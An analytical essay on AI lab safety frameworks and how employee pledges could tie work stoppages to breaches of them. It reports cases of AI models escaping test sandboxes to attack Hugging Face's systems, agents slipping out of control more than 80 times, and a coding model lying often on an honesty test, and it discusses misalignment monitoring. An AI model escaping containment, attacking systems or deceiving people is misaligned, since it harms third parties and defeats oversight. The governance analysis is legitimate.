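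**External review.** Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. The Trust approves the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report, with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days.

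A drafter could use these comments as evidence, for example by making the pledge depend on a reviewer disagreeing with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Reviewers must address whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims, so their comments would at least cover this one. But the duty to seek a review applies to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those it has itself concluded cross its threshold for automated AI research. In its November 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model, which leaves some doubt about whether the duty has begun.

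Only two clauses require Anthropic to delay its work, and both are in Appendix A, which covers commitments related to competitors.

The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

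The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then give its own highly capable models overall protections that match or exceed those competitors', and delay as needed until it can. Under a further clause, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but says it will not necessarily delay.

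Neither duty to delay applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two other labs all have highly capable models, and one of the other labs can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and its competitors don't all have strong protections, so it doesn't have to delay. Many signers would probably consider this the most dangerous situation. It may also be the most likely, since a single careless lab can create it.

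Anthropic also judges the facts about its competitors. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. The policy doesn't require it to announce its conclusion. The two duties are worded as they were in February's version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but the company has since revised the definition of a highly capable model that both duties depend on. A pledge that quotes the appendix should therefore quote the definition as well.

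The policy could also stop a project when Anthropic's case relies heavily on competitors' risks, because the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could presumably block the decision by refusing to approve the Risk Report. Getting both approvals is a firm procedural duty, and a drafter could write a clear trigger that applies if Anthropic goes ahead without them. But that trigger wouldn't help signers who think the board and the Trust approved something they shouldn't have.

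Any other pause is at the company's discretion. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require one. When Anthropic explained this addition in April 2026, it said it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. These statements matter to an employee trying to persuade management, but they don't include a promise that Anthropic could break.

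**Reporting noncompliance.** Staff who report a possible violation of Anthropic's policy can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it finds that a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

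A pledge could use this process as its trigger, taking effect when Anthropic substantiates a report that it has violated a named clause. Signers would then have the company's own conclusion that it had broken its policy. However, the word "may" lets Anthropic keep the finding private. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe. The reporting process and the outside check are probably both better as a first step before a pledge takes effect than as the trigger itself. For instance, a pledge could require signers to file a report and wait 30 days, which would give the company a chance to correct a mistake before hundreds of people stopped work.

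### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover possible harm that is significant but not severe. The Critical levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research (which Google calls ML R&D). There are only two Tracked levels, one for the same weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level when Google can't rule out that, without additional safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

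Google also sets alert thresholds a little below the Critical levels, so that it has warning before a model reaches them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical level and makes a response plan. An alert is a poor trigger for a pledge because that plan may include moving the threshold, if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the Critical level is still distant.

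**How Google decides that a risk is acceptable.** A model that has reached none of the levels is acceptable for further development and release. If a model has reached a misuse level, such as the one for cyberattacks, Google must assess that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company. This test applies only to external release. Google can consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weak safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk.

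The second test covers the security of the model's weights and also applies to further development. The model passes if its security reaches the level Google recommends, or if Google "otherwise" assesses the security as adequate, for example because it matches what other companies have for similar models. Google can even decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

For the Critical levels in AI research, the first test also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, but it does not cover further development. A drafter who wants Google to stop training a dangerous model can therefore use only the security test, and Google itself assesses whether it has met that test. Google's framework has no instruction to halt like the one in OpenAI's.

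The strongest rule in Google's framework allows release (and, in the case of AI research, high-risk internal use) only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". For a Critical level, that body must also have a safety case, a structured argument that Google has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. At the stealth level, Google must also carry out periodic risk assessments and add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them.

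Google's security levels are recommendations for the whole field. They come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. Google recommends level 2+ for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. It writes that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". If Google used level 3 security while training a model for which it recommends level 4, it could say that the rest of the field had not adopted level 4 either.

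The wording on disclosure is also weak. If a model reaches a Critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments, and it "may" consider telling other organisations. The framework does not give employees a right to see test results, describe a channel for reporting violations, or name the governance function. Google may well have internal rules on these points, but a pledge can't refer to rules its readers haven't seen.

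Google's best candidate for a trigger is therefore its rule on release and high-risk internal use, applied to AI research. The factors Google lists for the first test for AI research don't include other companies' models, so the company has less room to excuse itself by pointing to a competitor. The rule also covers internal use, where a model that automates research could do damage long before release.

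### Three draft triggers

OpenAI's safeguard duties and Anthropic's delay duties are conditional, while Google's best clause is a firm duty to follow a procedure. OpenAI's halt clause is the strongest of the three because it applies to development and OpenAI's employees can ask for some of the evidence. Signers at Anthropic who find the delay clauses too unlikely to apply could use the Risk Report trigger instead, though it goes beyond what the company promised.

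The drafts below closely follow each lab's wording and rely on the lab's own findings. A drafter who wants outsiders or the signers to judge whether a trigger has been met would have to add language saying so.

| Lab and clause | Grade | Draft trigger | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: halt at the Critical level | Conditional duty, because of section 4.3 | *OpenAI finds that a model has reached a Critical threshold and continues to develop it before specifying safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.* | OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard, even a weak one, before putting it into practice. |
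| Anthropic: duties to delay in Appendix A | Conditional duty | *Anthropic continues to develop or deploy highly capable models when either of the first two scenarios in Appendix A requires it to delay.* | One careless competitor in a close race is enough to remove the duty, and Anthropic judges whether a scenario applies. |
| Google DeepMind: approval before release or high-risk internal use | Firm duty, but only to follow a procedure | *Google releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level for AI research, or puts it to high-risk internal use, before its governance function has reviewed a safety case and found the remaining risk acceptable.* | The trigger doesn't cover training, and most employees may never learn whether the approval took place. |

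## Cases in which a lab was said to have broken its framework

Since 2025, critics have accused several labs of breaking their safety frameworks. Someone drafting a pledge can use these disputes to test its breach trigger before anyone's job depends on it. The sample trigger was *the lab trains past its stated threshold without its stated safeguards*. In each dispute, a signer would have had to decide whether this had happened, using what employees could have known at the time. Below, a case is "undecidable" if two careful signers could have read the same documents and disagreed about whether they had to stop work.

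### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that the model had reached the scores OpenAI set in advance on all three of its hacking tests. In the most realistic test, a series of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor completed 8. OpenAI thought a model at the High level would do well on all three tests, but that a model could do well on them without being High, so it concluded only that it could not rule High out. Chief executive Sam Altman left out this uncertainty in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits 'high'".

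The dispute was about one safeguard for this level: protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's framework describes the risk in one column of a table and lists the safeguards in the next. The risk column mentions models that could get around OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The safeguards column requires the protection but doesn't mention autonomy.

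The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put this protection in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had to provide the safeguards only if a model had both abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world's benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

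The critics seem to have the better reading. An appendix to the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that its protection against misalignment is good enough, with autonomy tests as the evidence. This suggests that a model's lack of autonomy is one way for OpenAI to meet the duty, provided it can show the test results, rather than an exemption from it. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

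OpenAI's account of what it meant is still believable. Elsewhere, the framework discusses requiring a misalignment report under the heading of long-range autonomy, which suggests that OpenAI's staff connected the two. But OpenAI published its account on the day it released the model, so employees who had signed a pledge before then would have had only the table to rely on.

If the duty did apply, OpenAI probably hadn't met it. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, but the monitoring ran alongside the agents' work and couldn't stop harm before it happened. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring was not adequate for the report its framework requires on the risks of internal use. It also wrote that the monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave.

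Employees could have read all of this on release day. They could also have seen how widely their colleagues were using the model, and requested a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But they still could not have settled whether the sample trigger had been met, because signers could have disagreed about whether "cannot rule out" means the model is past the threshold, and about whether the protection was a stated safeguard for a model without long-range autonomy. The trigger is also worded for the wrong stage, because it applies when the lab *trains* the model, while OpenAI owed this protection before large-scale internal *use*.

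### The Hugging Face attack, July 2026

Two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and two accusations followed. One was that the models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI should have halted their development. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

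Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, collected outside opinions on 25 July. Calvin thought the more capable of the two models, which OpenAI had not released, looked very much as if it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but saw a possible defence for OpenAI, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer whether the models were Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

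OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra was the first model it had designated as Critical and that Astra had played no part in the attack. It therefore seems never to have classified the unreleased July model as Critical. The trigger was not met if it depends on the lab's finding. If it depends on what the models could really do, the experts could not determine whether it was met, because they were judging from a short public account of the attack.

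The other accusation was that OpenAI still lacked the protection against misalignment required at the High level. Johnston asked Nolan, "where are the safeguards now". This accusation was the stronger of the two because OpenAI had said in February that the framework required the protection once a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy. In July, its models had reportedly worked on their own for days.

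OpenAI did monitor some of its models' work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring had concentrated on models in internal use and on the largest training runs, and had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools. The July models escaped during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could argue that a test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework doesn't define. Johnston's accusation therefore can't be settled either, though many signers would probably have found it persuasive.

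Few employees could have known about the problem beforehand. The state of California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Most signers would have learned of the attack from the company's announcement, but unlike outsiders, they could then have asked colleagues which monitoring was running.

### Astra, August and September 2026

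Astra is the closest any lab has come to having to obey a halt clause. That clause requires OpenAI to specify a Critical standard before development continues, and whether it did so depends on the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | It stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. |
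| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. |
| 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and many other workloads remained paused. |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run, with new safety and security requirements in place. |
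| 1 September | It confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. |
| 3 September | It released the model. |

By OpenAI's own findings, the halt requirement never had any effect, because OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same document in which it declared the safeguards sufficient. A halt would have mattered most in the three weeks after 7 August, when OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical but had not confirmed it. Another part of the framework covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it requires additional safeguards during development, not a halt.

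The two-week pause doesn't show that the halt clause worked either. In its September account, OpenAI described the pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had no part. The pause also covered only some training.

**Whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard.** OpenAI must have had some written requirements by 7 August, since it was pausing work that didn't meet them. That day it listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Eleven days later, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for frontier research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI thus accepted a real burden, and signers who stopped work in August would have been leaving a company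 that was already holding back its largest run.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a standard for the Critical level that lists the safeguards any model at that level needs and how to check that they are in place. The framework's appendix on safeguards covers only the High level. The safety overview describes Astra's protections in a few sentences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much more detail and includes a public summary of an internal report on whether the safeguards were good enough, but both documents explain what OpenAI did for one model.

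The halt clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so an internal document would have been enough. OpenAI probably had one by 28 August, when it restarted the large run. It is less clear that it had a complete one earlier in the month, when it was continuing smaller runs and still working out its requirements.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and an update would have been the natural place to state the standard. On 18 August it still wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, but two weeks later it released Astra under the existing one. OpenAI explained in the system card that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's ability to hack and to act autonomously. This fits how OpenAI had interpreted the disputed clause in February, so it seems to have kept applying that interpretation without rewriting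 the clause.

Signers would have had trouble judging for themselves whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a widely used browser, and after 29 hours it found a way to run commands on the underlying computer. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the normal protections, so the experts asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra too and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have tested different targets, but signers who relied on Irregular's tests could reasonably have concluded that Astra wasn't Critical.

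Employees could have found out much more easily whether a written standard existed. OpenAI had paused many internal workloads until they met the new requirements, so the people running those workloads had presumably seen the requirements. An employee could have asked for the document on 8 August and checked whether it covered the smaller runs that were still going.

The OpenAI trigger drafted earlier depends on the company finding that a model is Critical. It was probably not met, because OpenAI had put new requirements in place by the time it announced that finding. Whether the sample trigger was met could not be determined, because it refers to "stated safeguards" and the framework states none for the Critical level. A signer could conclude either that OpenAI had broken no stated requirement or that it had trained a Critical model without any stated safeguards.

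The question may come up again in biology. In September, OpenAI rated Astra High in that category and wrote that it was beginning to prepare for Critical. It was still expanding a list of safeguards to consider, so it probably didn't have a Critical standard for biology yet. Signers at OpenAI could ask for one before a model reaches Critical.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. According to the state, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents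 more than 80 times during testing.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The passage about internal policies doesn't name the Preparedness Framework, so it may refer to other rules. On the cover page, the state cites its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the California law that requires labs to follow their frameworks.

OpenAI's published account of the attack predates the lawsuit and doesn't directly answer the allegation. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that, according to tests it ran after the attack, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The state alleges, in part, that OpenAI deliberately leaves those safeguards out when it trains and experiments with models, which is compatible with OpenAI's claim.

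The complaint doesn't establish whether the sample trigger has been met. A lawsuit doesn't prove that a lab broke its framework, because a prosecutor can be wrong and many lawsuits end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing. A drafter might still want to use a lawsuit as the trigger, because it has a date and doesn't come from the lab. A court's finding that the lab broke its framework would be much better evidence, but it might come years after the model's release.

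### Google's Deep Think and xAI's coding model

Google updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for harder reasoning, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, asked the company whether it had published any such evaluations.

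A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the company added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with a separate safety report. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

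The jump in the score looks like a material increase by any ordinary meaning, so an evaluation was probably due even if Deep Think did run on the old model. But Google says it did an evaluation, and the words Gallagher quotes don't require it to publish one. Employees who worked on Deep Think would have known which model it used, but others may have had no way to find out.

The sample trigger was not met, because nobody showed or claimed that Deep Think had passed one of Google's thresholds. But the case shows a gap in the trigger, which can't catch a skipped evaluation because it applies only when a model is found to have passed a threshold. A lab that skips the evaluation may never find that out.

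In another case Gallagher describes, xAI published a limit of 50% lies on the MASK honesty test in August 2025. A week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objected that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater risk when it works as an agent.

As Gallagher reports the rule, it made no exception for coding models, so xAI broke its framework. This is the only clear breach among these cases, and any employee who knew the score could have recognised it. A trigger tied to that rule would have been met, although the sample would again need "releases" instead of "trains". The score was enough to tell whether the model was over the limit, but not which models the limit covered. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. That may be a coincidence,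 or the company may have started training with the test in mind.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it announced that it had not determined whether the model had reached this threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

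Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution on the day of release. They included classifiers, smaller models that scan conversations for attempts to get help with such weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed under the lower standard because Anthropic could still rule out that it had reached the threshold.

The sample trigger was not met, and signers could have worked this out from Anthropic's announcement. The company had described the ASL-3 standard in its policy long before it needed it, so employees could compare what it had promised with what it said it had done. The safeguards were also ready, so Anthropic could apply them without settling the hard question of whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

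Anthropic still judged its own compliance, and earlier that month it had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement. Signers whose pledge named the older text might have had grounds for dispute. This was also an easier test than the one OpenAI faced with Astra, because Anthropic had its safeguards ready and didn't need to halt anything.

### A redrafted breach trigger

The sample trigger produced a clear result mainly when nothing had gone wrong. The drafter can fix most of its problems by attaching to the pledge a short schedule that lists each threshold, the safeguard it requires and what the lab may not do without that safeguard.

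In February, OpenAI and its critics argued over whether "in conjunction with" in one column of a table limited a duty in the next. Signers can avoid such a dispute by copying the duty into their own schedule and stating whether any condition applies to it. They can also look for wording such as "with", "where relevant" and "for example" in the original and decide what each instance means for the pledge, so that any disagreement comes out before anyone signs.

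OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra had crossed a threshold in its framework, and Anthropic took the same position on Opus 4. The pledge should treat a model as past the threshold once the lab says this. That wouldn't punish a lab for being cautious, because the trigger also requires a missing safeguard, so Anthropic would not have triggered the pledge in May 2025.

**Safeguards that the lab never specified.** A pledge can't hold OpenAI to a standard for Critical safeguards that nobody outside a few teams has seen. The schedule can instead require a written standard that every signer can read. The standard doesn't have to be public, so the lab could keep details from attackers.

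In February, OpenAI defended its reading of its framework partly by citing its Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI, its leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group taking part. The board can reverse a decision, but it is also part of the company, so the lab is still judging itself. Signers could name a referee in the pledge, such as a retired judge or an academic with no stake in any lab, to decide only the questions that the lab's published statements leave open.

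The redrafted trigger might read:

*The signers will stop work if both of these things happen:*

1. *The lab states that a model has reached a threshold in the schedule, that it is treating the model as if it had, or that it cannot rule this out. If the signers ask the lab about a model in writing and get no clear answer within 14 days, the referee decides.*
2. *The lab goes ahead with an activity in the schedule without the safeguard listed beside it. For a High threshold, the lab has 30 days after a written request from the signers to put the safeguard in place.*

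*If the lab releases a new or updated model without the evaluations its framework requires, that is enough by itself.*

At OpenAI, the schedule for cybersecurity could be as short as this:

| Threshold | Safeguard | Activity that has to wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Protection against misalignment that the Safety Advisory Group has found sufficient, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy | Large-scale internal use, including automated tests |
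| Critical | A written Critical standard that every signer can read, and controls that meet it | Any training run meant to make the model more capable |

The second row leaves out evaluations and safety research, because signers would presumably want the lab to keep studying a dangerous model. It also lets the lab continue smaller training runs that already meet the standard, which is roughly what OpenAI says it did in August.

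With this trigger, signers in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could have sent their request on 5 February, since OpenAI was treating the model as High and had written that its monitoring wasn't adequate. The company would have had until early March to improve the monitoring or get a finding from the Safety Advisory Group that its protection was sufficient. If it had done neither, the signers would have had to stop work four months before the Hugging Face attack. It is hard to know whether better monitoring of internal coding agents would have prevented an attack that began during a test. But signers would at least have been pressing OpenAI on a weakness it had already described, when it could fix it fairly easily.

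In July, signers could have asked OpenAI whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical. The company had declined to tell Fortune, and if it had also declined to tell its own staff, the referee would have had to decide in early August. For Astra, the duty would have begun on 7 August, three weeks before the large run restarted. The outcome would then have depended on whether signers could read a written standard and whether the smaller runs met it. In the Deep Think case, signers at Google would have needed to establish only whether the company had carried out an evaluation before launch.

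The redraft has drawbacks. The words "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" contradict OpenAI's explanation of its framework, so the company could fairly say that the signers were holding it to a promise it never meant to make. A lab might also stop writing that it "cannot rule out" a threshold if the phrase triggers a deadline, so the signers need the right to ask. And the referee could see only public documents and whatever employees may lawfully share, which might not have been enough to settle what the July models could do.

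## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Employees who had tied a pledge to the first version would have relied mainly on the company's promise to pause when its safeguards weren't ready. They might also have counted on its promises to define the next safety level in advance and to make its models expensive to steal, even for governments. Anthropic has since withdrawn all three promises and added new duties, mostly duties to publish.

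### The original commitments

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its own models at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 later.

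Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures for a level. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) quadrupled, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model set off the warning before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic had to stop training it. The company could resume training only after putting the measures in place or showing that the test was too cautious.

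Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". Signers could have checked several of these commitments against a date or a number.

### Fewer fixed numbers in version 2.0

Anthropic removed most of the numbers in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. It doubled the longest interval between rounds of testing to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. Instead of using a fixed list of tasks, it would argue in a written report that a model was far enough below each threshold. A model that could copy itself and survive online would no longer automatically reach ASL-3, but would prompt more testing. Anthropic explained in its changelog that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods, that nobody could yet predict the right size for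 a buffer, and that the self-copying abilities it had first considered didn't call for ASL-3.

These changes loosened the policy, but version 2.0 was stricter in other ways. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research. It also committed to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 the following May.

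When Anthropic published version 2.0, it admitted four small failures to follow version 1.0. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and it had replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy. Some tests hadn't used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these failures had created much risk, and in three of the four cases it relaxed or reworded the requirement it had missed. A pledge that treated any departure from version 1.0 as a breach would have obliged employees to stop work over a three-day delay.

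### The promise to define the next level

In 2023, Anthropic wrote: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models." The idea was that the company would always know how to recognize the next level of danger before it built a model that might be close to it.

Version 2.0 moved the deadline for defining ASL-4. Anthropic would now assess a model against the ASL-4 thresholds "before deploying" it, so it could train an ASL-3 model before deciding what ASL-4 meant. The changelog doesn't list this among its notable changes.

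On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic dropped the promise. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The version 2.1 entry on Anthropic's web page of updates mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced, so signers who followed only that page would have missed the loosening.

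The same version also partly met the old promise. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, and split its AI research threshold into a lower and a higher level. It therefore had thresholds beyond ASL-3 seven weeks before it released Opus 4, but not the matching safeguards, which it planned to describe "in a future update". As of February 2026, Anthropic still called its higher levels "largely undefined". In version 3.0, it stopped using levels to set future requirements, calling lists of specific controls too rigid.

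### Who the weights had to be safe from

Under version 1.0, ASL-3 security had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal a model's weights. Anthropic wrote that states should be unable to steal them "without significant expense".

In version 2.0, Anthropic excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" from the attackers the standard covered, reasoning that an ASL-3 model wouldn't add much to what they could already do. In the changelog, Anthropic said it had "clarified" the standard's scope. A signer who had read version 1.0 would probably have called the change a loosening, because the company no longer had to make targeted theft expensive for a state.

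The standard still covered theft by most employees. It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly a skilled employee working for a foreign government, and version 2.1 kept that wording. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed the footnote in version 2.2 to exclude "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the people best placed to commit it, even if they were acting on their own behalf.

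Anthropic explained its reasoning for each danger that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought they were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft. For automated AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

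The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because one employee who put stolen weights online could give a very large number of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but in 2023 it treated theft as the main reason for ASL-3 security.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and didn't say whether it could have met the older standard by 22 May. It may have narrowed the requirement because it was about to fall short, or its security staff may have concluded, while preparing for the release, that the requirement was too burdensome for the protection it gave. Nobody outside the company could have told which explanation was right, though employees on the security team probably could.

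### How the pause weakened and then disappeared

Version 2.0 kept the pause but made it more specific. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, provided these gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Deletion was a firmer commitment than in version 1.0, which required only a meeting about whether to delete. The detailed rules covered only ASL-3, so they had little left to apply to once Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025.

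By then the policy also had an escape clause, in a footnote to the rule about policy changes. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. The reason was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

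In version 1.0, Anthropic took nearly the opposite position. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The changelog doesn't mention the footnote under any version. Anthropic probably added it in the 2024 rewrite, since versions 2.1 and 2.2 were narrow revisions. The footnote may have been the most important loosening of the policy before 2026, and signers would have had to compare the full texts to find it.

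In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it "will restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it fails to meet the ASL-3 standard. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, removed this commitment to pause and kept a duty to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors. Anthropic wrote in the new version that it could not "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the safeguards it recommends for the industry.

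In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't establish that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
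- **Governments hadn't acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to take the same precautions. US policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company.** According to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes, protecting weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

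Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

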